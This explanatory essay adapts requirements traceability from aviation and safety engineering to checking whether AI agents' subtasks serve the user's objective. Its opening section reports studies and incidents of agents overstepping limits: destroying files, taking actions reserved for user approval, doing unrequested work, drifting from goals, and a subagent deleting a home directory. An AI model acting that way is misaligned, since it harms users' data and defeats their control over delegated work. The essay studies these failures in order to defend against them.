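# Requirements traceability as a model for justifying the subtasks of AI agents

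## What is requirements traceability, and why apply it to AI subtasks?

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording where each requirement on a system came from and which parts of the design, code and tests deal with it. Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices, railway equipment and other safety-critical systems have to keep these records because they must argue to an assessor that the product is safe, and the argument has to account for every safety requirement in this way.

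People who hand work to AI agents now face a version of the same problem. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages in pursuit of a goal. In many current systems one agent, the orchestrator, divides a person's objective into subtasks and assigns them to other agents, the subagents. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) creates its subagents as it works through a task. In the *Orchestral AI* (2026) software framework, a subagent can call subagents of its own, to any depth, and each returns only the essential results to the agent that called it. The person who set the objective may therefore see only the request and the finished product, with several layers of subtasks in between that no human wrote or read.

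### Work that nobody asked for

Some of what happens in those layers has no connection to the request. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same request to tidy up, and three of them destroyed an old configuration file. *SNARE* (2026) paired four coding-agent programs with five language models and ran each pair 500 times. In 19.51% of harmless requests, the agent did something it had no authority to do, usually alongside the task itself. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since the scenarios were designed to elicit this behaviour. OpenAI found in its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models that they go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though at low absolute rates.

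Tests of the end result tend to miss all this, because the agent does deliver what the person wanted. On the system-administration tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents left behind test scripts and drafts that nobody had requested in up to 79% of runs. (The 79% is the worst case; on coding tasks the corresponding maximum was 10.33%.)

Other subtasks start out relevant but later stop being so. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In its single-agent example, the agent has to identify an actress, finds her with its first search, and then runs three more searches on the same film. In its multi-agent example, a verifier meant to admit only sound answers keeps rejecting correct answers from the searching agents. In both examples, each step looks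 reasonable to someone who knows only the subgoal.

An agent may also keep working toward an objective that has changed. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned checkable tasks into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request. The models kept acting on requests that the user had dropped or changed. Across 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more withdrawn and superseded material.

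Agents seem to take more unauthorized actions when a task is divided repeatedly. For *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions for their own approval. For example, an agent may have to draft a referral letter and have access to a tool that faxes it, but need the user's approval to send it. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Agents under one level of supervision did so in 2.7%, and agents under three levels did so in 19.8%. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment does not show which of these factors caused the increase.

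In a simple model of how such losses could add up, each handoff loses a share ε of what the person meant, so k handoffs lose 1 − (1 − ε)^k. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses ε = 3%, which gives a loss of about 14% of the original intent for a chain of five agents and about 26% for a chain of ten. The 3% is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that no agent repairs an earlier loss.

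In a notorious case from July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory instead. Xu and colleagues use this case to introduce their problem. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI explained that such deletions happen when the model tries to overwrite a variable that points to a temporary directory and wipes the home directory by accident. On that account, the clean-up served the user's request but the agent carried it out wrongly, which is a different fault from doing work without a purpose.

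When a task fails, it is hard to find out where it went wrong. *SemaClaw* (2026) discusses designs in which the orchestrator decides each step as it goes and nobody declares in advance how the subtasks depend on one another. After a failure, somebody has to reconstruct the orchestrator's reasoning to learn whether it divided the work badly, a subagent did its part badly, or the handoff garbled the instructions.

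### How engineers trace requirements

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, with people instead of agents. A large project also starts with a few broad aims and ends in thousands of small tasks, and the person who writes a piece of code may never have met the person who wanted it.

Their remedy begins with the requirement, a statement of something a system must do, or a limit it must stay within, written so that somebody can check it. Engineers write requirements in levels. The top level covers the whole product, the next covers its software or hardware, and below that come the design, the code and the tests. A requirement written to help meet a higher-level one is its child, and the higher-level one is the parent. A trace link is a recorded connection from one item to another that the first serves or checks. An item can have several parents, and a parent usually has several children.

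The software researchers Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein gave the usual definition of requirements traceability in 1994: the "ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards (quoted in Rempel, 2016, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*). They included in that life the requirement's origins, specification, development, and use in the finished product, along with all its revisions.

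*A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024) covers 77 articles from three decades on tracing requirements back to origins such as interviews, meeting records and older systems. It finds much less research on this than on tracing requirements forward to code. For an AI agent, the origin would be the conversation in which a person stated the objective.

Engineers commonly keep the links in a table, the traceability matrix. Here is a small invented one for an infusion pump, a hospital device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein:

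| System requirement | Software requirement | Design element | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: warn the nurse within 5 seconds of a blocked line | P1.1: read the line pressure twice a second | Pressure monitor | Test A |
| P1 | P1.2: sound the alarm when pressure stays too high for 2 seconds | Alarm controller | |
| P2: stop the pump when the bag is empty | | | |
| | P3.1: play a melody at start-up | Sound player | Test B |

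NASA's *SWE-052*, the entry on two-way tracing in its software engineering handbook, gives advice on building a traceability table. Each requirement gets a unique number that shows its place in the hierarchy, as P1.1 does under P1. Each appears once, with all its parents beside it. Engineers fill in the table from left to right as the project advances, and can then read it in either direction.

Forward tracing starts from a parent and looks for whatever serves it. In the pump's matrix, it shows that P2 is an uncovered requirement, meaning that no software requirement serves it. As things stand, the pump will therefore keep running on an empty bag. Forward tracing also shows that P1.2 has no test.

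Backward tracing starts from a piece of work and looks for its reason. The start-up melody has a design element and a test but nothing in the first column, so it is an orphan, an item that should have a parent but has none recorded. According to Westfall (2006), in *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, the purpose of backward tracing is to keep a project from growing beyond its requirements, a habit engineers call gold plating. NASA's guidance draws on this article and adds a safety reason, that unnecessary features bring complexity and more places where problems can occur.

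The terms vary a little, but the two questions are the same everywhere. An older NASA text, reproduced in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, calls a requirement without a parent orphaned and one without a child widowed. In the version that the consultancy wibas publishes, taken from a widely used model of good development practice, the questions are whether the project has completely addressed every source requirement and whether every lower-level requirement has a valid source.

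A matrix also helps when a requirement changes. If the hospital decides that the nurse needs a warning within 3 seconds, an engineer can follow the links forward from P1 and list what to revisit. If the hospital drops P1, the same list shows which work is no longer justified.

When an orphan is found, NASA's guidance is for the project team and its assurance staff to discuss whether the item is necessary and, if it is, to add the missing source. Safety standards have more detailed rules for handling orphans.

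### An objective with two clauses

Now suppose that the owner of an online shop gives an orchestrator this objective: the shop's checkout page loads in under 2 seconds, and customers see no change. It has two objective clauses, O1 for the speed and O2 for the absence of visible change. The orchestrator creates five subtasks, assigns each to a subagent, and records which clause each one serves:

| Subtask | O1: checkout page loads in under 2 seconds | O2: customers see no change |
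|---|---|---|
| T1: compress the images | ✓ | |
| T2: load the payment script later | ✓ | |
| T3: remove the fraud check | ✓ | |
| T4: rewrite the product descriptions | | |
| T5: build a private test copy of the page | | |

Tracing the table backwards, from the subtasks to the clauses, shows that T4 is an orphan. New product descriptions do not make the checkout page faster, and customers would see them. The subagent that opened the shop's files may have judged the old text clumsy. Someone who checked only the final loading time would not learn of the change until a customer or supplier noticed it.

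Reading the table forwards shows that no subtask covers O2. Three subtasks work on speed, but none addresses the owner's other wish, even by comparing the page before and after. An orchestrator can easily leave this gap because O2 is a wish for something to stay the same, so a planner that turns wishes into jobs has no obvious job to create for it.

T3 is harder to judge. Its link to a parent is accurate, since a page that skips the fraud check will load sooner, but hardly any shop owner would want the agent to skip it. A check that looks only for a parent would pass T3, so we also need to know when a link to a parent justifies the child.

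T5 is the reverse case, a subtask that has no link but may be sensible. A private copy doesn't make any page faster, and customers never see it, but a careful engineer would want one before changing a page that takes payments. Papers on agents treat such work inconsistently. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* counts unrequested test files as a violation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a finer rubric that distinguishes requested work, necessary collateral, scope expansions and destructive shortcuts, and it treats an extra action more leniently if the task strictly required it. Whether T5 would qualify for that leniency is debatable, since a subagent could compress the images on the live page without a copy.

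### How far the comparison carries

Two of the experiments above tested remedies that resemble tracing. Zhang and colleagues built a program that writes out the requirements currently in force before the model answers, and the mean score on one of their test sets rose from 0.367 to 0.467. Xu and colleagues tried a monitor that compares each pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six of their model configurations, and the share of tasks completed fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. When they instead had the agents pass the permissions from one to the next, the checks blocked required work, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. These results make it plausible that agents benefit from an explicit record that goes back to the person's request. However, neither remedy checks what a subtask is for, and an agent can have permission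 to do something that doesn't serve the request. The shop's owner, for example, may well have given the agent the right to edit product descriptions.

The biggest difference from engineering is time. Engineers write and review requirements over months. NASA advises projects to review the matrix at each major phase and to make one person responsible for it, because maintaining the links takes a lot of labour. An orchestrator creates a subtask in seconds, and in *AOrchestra* the action that delegates a subtask also starts the subagent, so there is no natural pause for a person to review the subtask. At that speed, a program would have to do any checking, at least for most subtasks.

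A subtask also differs from a requirement because it is an activity. Someone can finish the subtask "compress the images" without making the page load any sooner. An engineer would put a requirement above it, such as "the images on the checkout page total less than 300 kilobytes", and trace that requirement to O1. Agents mostly skip this middle step. The objective clauses are also less precise than requirements. O1 doesn't specify the device or connection on which the page must load in 2 seconds, and O2 doesn't specify whether a slightly blurrier photograph counts as a change. A requirements engineer would ask the owner to clarify both before anyone linked anything to them.

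Finally, when an engineer records a traceability link, at least one colleague or assessor usually reads it and can reject it. If an orchestrator fills in the table for its own subtasks, the model that created T3 also writes the reason for it.

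## What do safety standards demand, and what happens to a requirement with no parent?

The most detailed rules for orphan requirements come from aviation. Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. It is published by RTCA, an American non-profit, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. The current edition dates from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

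Nobody has to use DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises it as one acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance with the regulations. It does so in a circular it still lists as active, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and to have the agency's approval. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C should meet every objective that applies to its software. One with established processes under the previous edition, DO-178B from 1992, may keep using them for new software if they have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software of at least equal criticality, but it may not then claim to have met DO-178C.

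### From the aircraft down to the test

The chain of links in DO-178C runs from the needs of the aircraft system to test results. The table below shows an invented example, a low-fuel warning, and its last column gives the software levels at which each link must exist. Level A is for software whose failure would be most dangerous, and Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

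| Item | Example | Link required at |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew when a tank holds less than 200 kg of fuel | (top of the software's chain) |
| High-level requirement | Show the low-fuel caption within 1 second of the measured quantity falling below 200 kg | Levels A to D |
| Low-level requirement | Average the last eight sensor readings and compare the result with 200 | Levels A to C |
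| Source code | The function that does this | Levels A to C |
| Tests | Feed in readings just above and just below 200 kg and check the caption | Levels A to D for high-level requirements, A to C for low-level ones |

High-level requirements describe how the software behaves as seen from the rest of the aircraft, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. George Romanski, who runs the verification company Verocel, explains this distinction in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014). He insists that engineers write tests from the requirements, because tests generated from the code only confirm that the code does what it does.

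At Level A, tracing extends from the source code to the machine code. The compiler, which translates the first into the second, sometimes adds instructions that correspond to nothing in the source. The developer has to find these and verify that they are correct.

Engineers must be able to follow the links in both directions. DO-178B already expected this, although its wording was unclear. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, reviewers always checked both directions in practice. DO-178C, the 2011 edition, made the links a separate item of evidence called trace data.

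The standard leaves the format open. The certification consultant Frédéric Pothon explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012) that what matters is that the links serve their purpose. Links between levels of requirements let a reviewer confirm that the lower level implements the whole of the higher one. A link from a requirement to a test case shows that somebody planned to test it, and links from the test case to the written procedure and from the procedure to the result show that somebody carried out the plan.

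A link without an explanation can be hard to interpret when a requirement has several parents or children. Romanski reports that auditors kept asking his company, Verocel, to explain such relationships. It now attaches a written commentary to any link that isn't obvious, and gives the commentary an identifier, a version number and a review status, like a requirement.

### What a higher software level adds

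Before development starts, engineers work out how each system could contribute to a failure of the aircraft and how severe that failure would be. According to LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, they follow ARP4754B, a companion standard for whole aircraft systems. The severity sets the software level. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* lists five levels: A for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. By the usual count, DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

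One group of objectives concerns how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D has no such objective.

DO-178C also relaxed the rules on Level D evidence. Under DO-178B, developers had to produce low-level requirements and source code at Level D, but almost none of the objectives for verifying them applied. Since 2011 they no longer have to submit either as evidence. Pothon points out that this makes it easier to use bought-in software whose vendor keeps the source private. Developers may still need the source code for other objectives, such as rebuilding the program later.

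According to *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, a guide by the consultancy AFuzion, someone other than the author must check the requirements when a failure could be hazardous (Level B) or catastrophic (Level A). DO-178C's own tables require this independence when checking whether high-level requirements comply with system requirements, and likewise further down the chain, but not when checking that trace links exist. Engineers may therefore check their own links at any level, but at Levels A and B someone else must judge whether each child requirement satisfies its parent.

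### Two meanings of "derived requirement"

DO-178C allows some requirements to have no parent, although it is commonly summarised as requiring one for every requirement. Its category of derived requirements covers those that are "not directly traceable to higher level requirements" and those that specify behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements specify.

Suppose that the programmers of the fuel warning add a requirement to restart the processor if the main program has not reported for 50 milliseconds. This requirement has no direct parent because nobody who specified the fuel system asked for it. It comes from the programmers' sensible decision about how to recover when the software freezes, and DO-178C allows it to stay.

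Suppose they add a second requirement, that the software ignore any reading that differs by more than 20% from the one before. Fuel sloshes in flight, and without this rule the caption would flicker on and off. The requirement traces easily to the low-fuel warning, but it also goes beyond it, because the software would now ignore a sudden real loss of fuel from a ruptured tank. The 2011 definition covers this case too. Pothon notes that a requirement can have a parent and still count as derived, although he thinks the older wording already allowed this reading. He adds that a team needs experience and maturity to apply the idea correctly. That makes sense, because no program can find this kind of derived requirement by looking for missing links.

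Developers have to identify a derived requirement as derived, record the reason it exists, and pass it to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who carry out the safety assessment. The obligation to give a reason became explicit only in 2011. Under the FAA guide, the agency's engineers should look for the justification, reviewable evidence that the developer sent the requirement on, and a response from the system side. Developers have to pass on derived high-level requirements even at Level D. The *Transition from Requirements Review Checklist* (2022), which a team fills in before it leaves the requirements stage, includes a question about this for all four levels.

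The safety review makes up for the missing parent. The assessors based their analysis on the requirements they knew about, which did not include a restart. They may know that a restart blanks the fuel display for two seconds, and that two seconds matter during a landing. The programmer who wrote the requirement may know neither fact.

Other engineers use "derived" in almost the opposite sense. In a guide to trace links, Jama Software (2022) describes a tool that connects a derived requirement to "the requirement it came from". In this sense, engineers work out a derived requirement from a parent, so it must have one. NASA's systems engineering handbook (2016 revision) uses the term for requirements that arise from constraints, from the chosen design, or from what higher-level direction implies. Its checklist includes whether every requirement traces to a higher-level requirement or to the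 scope of the mission.

Practitioners confuse the two senses. In *Setting a dynamic attribute*, a forum discussion among users of requirements software, one contributor writes that "ALL derived requirements exist to satisfy some higher level requirement". This is partly true. The processor restart does ultimately serve the low-fuel warning, since a frozen computer can't warn anybody. But a reviewer would learn very little from a link on that basis, because almost anything that keeps the computer running could be linked in the same way. DO-178C calls instead for a specific reason and a second opinion.

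The difference matters for programs that check links. A program that uses the NASA sense should report the processor restart as an error until somebody adds a parent. One that uses the DO-178C sense should prompt for the reason and check that the safety assessors have seen the requirement.

### Mistakes, unexplained code and inactive code

A requirement without a parent is not necessarily derived, because somebody may have forgotten to record the link. If the programmers of the fuel warning wrote the averaging requirement and never linked it to the caption, they only need to check that the link is correct and add it. If they find that the airline cancelled the parent months ago, they should remove the averaging requirement, or declare it derived and justify it.

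A tool can easily confuse these cases. The same forum discussion contains a short script that labels a requirement as derived whenever it has no outgoing link to another requirement. If someone forgets a link, the script labels an ordinary requirement as derived, and the mistake disappears from the list of orphans. The obligation to give a reason for each derived requirement offers some protection, since nobody will have written one for the mislabeled requirement.

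Sometimes code has no requirement behind it. DO-178C calls this extraneous code, and it includes dead code, which is in the finished program because of a design error and can never run. Suppose a programmer wrote a routine to show the fuel in gallons for a customer who then withdrew, and left the routine in. When the team measures which code its requirement-based tests exercise, the gallons routine shows up as code that never ran.

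The team then has to find out why the code did not run. According to Romanski, unexecuted code suggests that the requirements are incomplete or that the software has behaviour beyond them. It can also mean that the tests are incomplete, that a programmer added a check for abnormal conditions, or that the compiler inserted something. The team writes any missing requirement or test and removes code that has no purpose. But DO-178C, as Pothon explains, lets extraneous code stay in the source if the team has procedures to keep it out of future releases and can show that it is absent from the finished program.

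This method finds only code that the tests do not run. A routine that saves a copy of every fuel reading would run during every test, so the coverage figures would not reveal it. To find it, someone has to trace the source code back to the low-level requirements and notice that no requirement calls for saving anything. Neither check is compulsory at Level D.

Deactivated code is code that developers switch off on purpose. For example, an aircraft maker may use one program for a whole family of aircraft, including a routine for a third fuel tank that only the long-range model has. The routine is deactivated on the other models. It has a requirement, so it is not an orphan and the developers may keep it, but it could start running on the wrong aircraft.

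Johnson's *Software Development* records that DO-178B already required developers to describe how they would keep inactive code from being enabled. According to the FAA guide, some developers took this to mean that only the mechanism for keeping the code disabled needed careful development. DO-178C states more clearly that developers must plan for inactive code from the start, design a protection mechanism, and develop the code as carefully as the rest. For code that no version of the aircraft will ever run, they may be able to use a lower software level or do less verification.

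### Other industries

ARP4754B takes the same approach to derived requirements for whole aircraft systems as DO-178C does for software. Outside aviation, ISO 26262 is the main standard for cars, and IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems from which several industries have developed their own. NASA has its own software rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes nonbinding guidance on what its reviewers expect to see.

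| Standard and edition | What must trace to what | What happens to gaps |
|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B (2023), aircraft systems | Aircraft functions to system requirements, and these to requirements on each piece of hardware and software | The developer records the reason for a requirement with no parent, and safety assessors examine its effect on the aircraft's functions |
| ISO 26262 (2018), cars | Each safety requirement to its source one level up, to its children or the design that fulfils it, and to its verification | Each safety requirement needs a source. If tests leave too much code unexercised, the team adds tests or justifies the shortfall |
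| IEC 61508 (2010), general | System safety requirements to software safety requirements, then to design and tests, and safety requirements back to the perceived safety need | At the two highest of four integrity levels, a team that omits the tracing has to justify this and agree it with the assessor |
| NPR 7150.2D (2022), NASA software | Higher-level requirements to software requirements, design and code; software requirements also to tests, hazards and recorded defects | The team and its assurance staff decide whether the item is necessary and, if so, add the missing source |
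| FDA guidance (2002 and 2023), medical devices | Software requirements to system requirements and the risk analysis; code to design and tests | The maker's own analysis should show that each part of the code has a specification behind it, with no separate route for a part that has none |

The five standards in the table agree on most of what engineers should link but differ more on what to do when a link is missing. Only the aviation standard has a formal process for accepting a requirement with no parent as legitimate. ISO 26262 uses "derived" for a requirement worked out from a parent, which is not what the word means in aviation.

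NASA puts more weight on hazards than the others do. According to its handbook, assurance staff must confirm that the links are complete and up to date, and that they include a link to any hazard that involves software. Such a link could help with the processor restart, because even if the restart has no parent requirement, an engineer can link it to the hazard of a blank display, and somebody who later works on that hazard will find it. Projects do not always meet these demands.

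### The test copy again

T5, the subtask to build a private test copy of the shop's checkout page, had no link to either clause of the owner's objective, so it is a good candidate for the aviation route. The orchestrator marks T5 as derived in the DO-178C sense and records a reason, for example that the other subagents will change a page that takes payments and should not experiment on the live one. It then sends T5 to someone who knows the whole shop and did not propose the subtask, possibly the owner.

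The reviewer must consider how the copy could affect the rest of the shop. The copy may contain the password for the payment service, and anyone who guesses its address may be able to open it. If a subagent places a test order on it, the shop may charge a real card or send a real parcel. The reviewer might therefore approve T5 only if the copy uses the payment service's test mode and the agent deletes the copy afterwards. Checking only whether T5 makes the page faster would lead to neither condition.

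An orchestrator could also try to find a parent for T5. O2 requires that customers see no change, and working on a private copy keeps half-finished pages away from them. An engineer who uses "derived" in the NASA sense might well accept this link. But once T5 has a parent, it passes a simple check for orphans, and nobody considers the payment password. Under the 2011 wording of DO-178C, T5 would still count as derived because it adds a second checkout page that is not in O2, so it would still go to the reviewer.

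T4, which rewrites the product descriptions, could go through the same process. The subagent would have to give a reason for it, perhaps that the old text was clumsy, and the reviewer would compare that reason with O2 and reject the task. If the subagent could approve its own reason, T4 would pass as easily as T5.

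## When does a link to a parent justify the child?

A trace link records someone's belief that two items are connected, but not the reason for that belief or whether the children together are enough to meet the parent. If the orchestrator had created only T1, the image compression, O1 would count as covered in the shop's table even if the page remained far too slow.

### Writing the reason down

The textbook *Requirements Engineering*, by Hull, Jackson and Dick, gives the example of a military vehicle that a driver must be able to deploy over "terrain type 4A". Three system requirements link to this one: power to all wheels, ground clearance of at least 25 cm, and a weight of at most 1.5 tonnes. The links show that all three have some role in crossing the terrain, but not why weight matters or whether any requirements are missing.

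The textbook's remedy, rich traceability, links the parent to its children through a satisfaction argument, a short statement of why the children are enough. For the vehicle, the argument is that terrain 4A is soft wet mud, which calls for limits on weight, clearance and power. The chapter *Advanced Traceability* gives a fuller version, which adds a requirement for three axles and the fact that this terrain can support half a tonne per axle. The reader can then check the weight limit, because three axles at half a tonne each make 1.5 tonnes. If a designer later proposes two axles, the reader can work out that the limit has to fall to 1 tonne.

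An argument also records how the children combine. In another of the chapter's examples, a cooker must boil 10 litres of water in 4 minutes in a flat-bottomed pan. Its three children are a 3 kW electric plate, a gas ring, and a gas supply at a stated pressure. A plain matrix would mark each with the same tick. The argument records that the cooker needs either the electric plate or both the gas ring and the gas supply, so a maker who can't obtain electric plates can still meet the requirement with gas.

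The cooker example also shows that a written argument can be wrong. Heating 10 litres of water from 20°C to boiling takes about 3,350 kilojoules, which a 3 kW plate needs more than 18 minutes to supply. In 4 minutes it warms the water by about 17 degrees. The figures are presumably there only to illustrate the notation, but a reader can check the claim that the plate performs well enough with school physics, while the three links alone would give them nothing to test.

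Facts about the world can also stop being true. The chapter describes a series of accidents on the New York underground in the 1970s. The signalling software relied on an assumption about how far a train travels before it stops, which was right at first. Over the years trains grew heavier and needed more distance to stop, so the unchanged software no longer met its requirements. If engineers record such an assumption and link it to the requirements that rely on it, they can find those requirements when the trains change.

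Satisfaction arguments take a lot of work. On the modernisation of Britain's West Coast railway line, about 500 of them connected the high-level requirements to those on subsystems, and two to five engineers maintained them for about three years. If the engineers worked on nothing else, that comes to roughly three to seven working days per argument. According to the textbook, the greater confidence the arguments brought was well worth the effort, but it gives no measurement of the benefit.

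### Facts about the world

The theory behind such arguments comes largely from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (no relation to the textbook's Jackson), who worked on formal methods for requirements in the 1990s. They separate the machine, meaning whatever someone will build, from the part of the world it should improve. Zave summarises their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". A requirement describes the world as people want it to be, while a specification describes only what the machine does at its boundary with the world. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) adds that a specification must tell the implementer enough to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment.

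Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* explains the difference between a requirement and a specification with a car whose handbrake releases itself. The requirement is that the handbrake releases when the engine speeds up. The specification is that the software sets the variable handBrakeCtrl to "off" when the variable motor.Regime has the value "up". A programmer can implement this without having seen a car. To show that the specification meets the requirement, an engineer has to assume that motor.Regime is "up" exactly when the engine speeds up, and that the brake is released exactly when handBrakeCtrl is "off".

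In general, van Lamsweerde writes the relation as

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

SPEC stands for the specifications, ASM for the assumptions, DOM for facts that hold regardless of what anyone builds, such as laws of physics, and Req for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the statement on the right is true in every situation where all the statements on the left are true. The statements on the left must also be consistent with one another. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

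The handbrake passes this test in two replacements. The engineer starts with the specification and uses the assumption about the sensor to replace "motor.Regime is up" with "the engine speeds up". The engineer then uses the assumption about the brake to replace "handBrakeCtrl is off" with "the handbrake releases". The result is the requirement. If the sensor sticks, the software can follow its specification while the brake stays on.

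Engineers can chain such arguments upwards. The engine's speed matters to drivers only because the handbrake should release when they want to start. To connect the two, engineers must also assume that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses it exactly when they want to start. Each step of the reasoning is valid, but the first assumption is false, because an air conditioner also speeds up the engine when it comes on. On a hot day, the brake could therefore release when nobody wants to move.

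Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar cause may lie behind a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 ran into trouble while landing in Warsaw on a rainy day. This possibly happened because its braking logic assumed that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, an aircraft can aquaplane, moving without its wheels turning.

He finds such errors by denying each assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the denial true. For example, the air conditioner can make the engine speed up when the driver isn't pressing the pedal. Engineers then judge how likely and how serious each circumstance is. They can weaken the requirement or let the driver release the brake with a button.

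### When a set of subgoals is good enough

Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed a method called KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", which applies this reasoning throughout a hierarchy of goals. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* gives three conditions that subgoals SG₁ to SGₙ must meet to correctly refine a parent goal G. Dom stands for the known facts about the world, and ⊭ means "does not entail".

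| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊨ G | If all the subgoals are met and the facts hold, the parent is met |
| Consistency | {SG₁, …, SGₙ, Dom} ⊭ false | The subgoals and the facts can all be true at the same time |
| Minimality | {all SGⱼ except SGᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G, for each i from 1 to n | If any one subgoal is left out, the rest no longer guarantee the parent |

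An incomplete refinement misses requirements, and a non-minimal one adds unnecessary ones. These faults resemble the uncovered requirements and orphans in a traceability matrix, but they are harder to see because an incompletely refined parent still has some children, and an unnecessary child may have a link that looks valid.

The consistency condition is needed because contradictory subtasks logically entail any parent goal. Suppose an orchestrator tells one subagent to delete every script from the checkout page and another to keep the payment script. The two subtasks cannot both succeed, so the completeness condition is met automatically, whether the parent goal is a loading time of 2 seconds or 2 milliseconds.

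A set of subgoals can easily look complete when one is missing. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* gives the example of a goal that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. The goal has two subgoals: a train moves on when the signal shows "go", and the signal eventually shows "go". A program that searched for a counterexample found one in which the train goes back to the previous block, so the goal also needs the subgoal that the train waits where it is until the signal changes.

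The program searches for a sequence of events that satisfies every subgoal and every fact but violates the parent:

SG₁ ∧ … ∧ SGₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If such a sequence exists, it often suggests what is missing. Because the user has to limit the length of the sequences, the search can reveal a fault in a refinement but can't prove that it has none. A theorem prover could prove that, but it needs an expert user and gives little help when a proof fails. KAOS therefore also has a catalogue of common refinements already proved correct, such as reaching a goal by way of a milestone. Engineers can fit their own goals into these without repeating the proof.

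### The arithmetic of the checkout page

Suppose that the shop's checkout page takes 3.4 seconds to load. Suppose also that compressing the images (T1) saves 0.7 seconds, loading the payment script later (T2) saves 0.5, removing the fraud check (T3) saves 0.6, and these savings can be added together. These assumptions are part of Dom. The parent is O1, that the page loads in under 2 seconds, and the subgoals are the results of the three subtasks.

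| Subtasks completed | Time saved | Page loads in | O1 met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, T3 | 1.8 s | 1.6 s | Yes |
| T2, T3 | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | No |
| T1, T3 | 1.3 s | 2.1 s | No |
| T1, T2 | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | No |

The top row shows that the refinement is complete, and the other three rows show that it is minimal. It is also consistent, since nothing prevents all three subtasks from succeeding together. T3 is therefore linked to O1, and the three subtasks are sufficient for O1 together but not without T3, yet hardly any shop owner would approve T3.

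The result depends on the assumption that the savings add up, which may be false. If the browser fetches the images and the payment script at the same time, speeding up one may save little time while the page still waits for the other. The three subtasks leave a margin of 0.4 seconds, so an overlap of 0.5 seconds would put the page at 2.1 seconds and the argument would fail. Supposing the assumption is false, as van Lamsweerde recommends, would prompt somebody to measure the page after T1 and T2 instead of adding up estimates.

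Minimality also means only that O1 fails if T3 is missing from this particular set, and another set might meet O1 without T3. Suppose a sixth subtask, T6, deletes code that the page no longer uses and saves 0.5 seconds. T1, T2 and T6 together would bring the page to 1.7 seconds without removing the fraud check. KAOS records such alternatives as different ways to meet the same parent, like the electric and gas versions of the cooker.

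If the orchestrator assigns all four of T1, T2, T3 and T6, the page loads in 1.1 seconds. The set is no longer minimal, since the shop could drop any one of the four and the page would still load in 1.8 seconds or less. It can't drop two, because the page would then take at least 2.1 seconds. The minimality condition gives no reason to drop T3 rather than T1. For such choices, KAOS has soft goals, which express preferences between alternatives and which no alternative meets absolutely. An owner who would rather keep the protection against fraud would drop T3.

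### Adding a third clause

A shop owner may never say that the page must remain secure, because it seems too obvious. Suppose that the owner does say it, as a third clause, O3: no security control is weakened. Dom already contains, or should contain, the fact that the fraud check is a security control. Then

{T1, T2, T3, O3, Dom} ⊨ false

because in no possible situation is the fraud check gone and every security control as strong as before. The inconsistency shows up only if somebody checks the subtasks of O1 together with O3. A checker who takes the clauses one at a time would find O1's subtasks complete, consistent and minimal, exactly as before, and might separately report that O3 has no subtasks.

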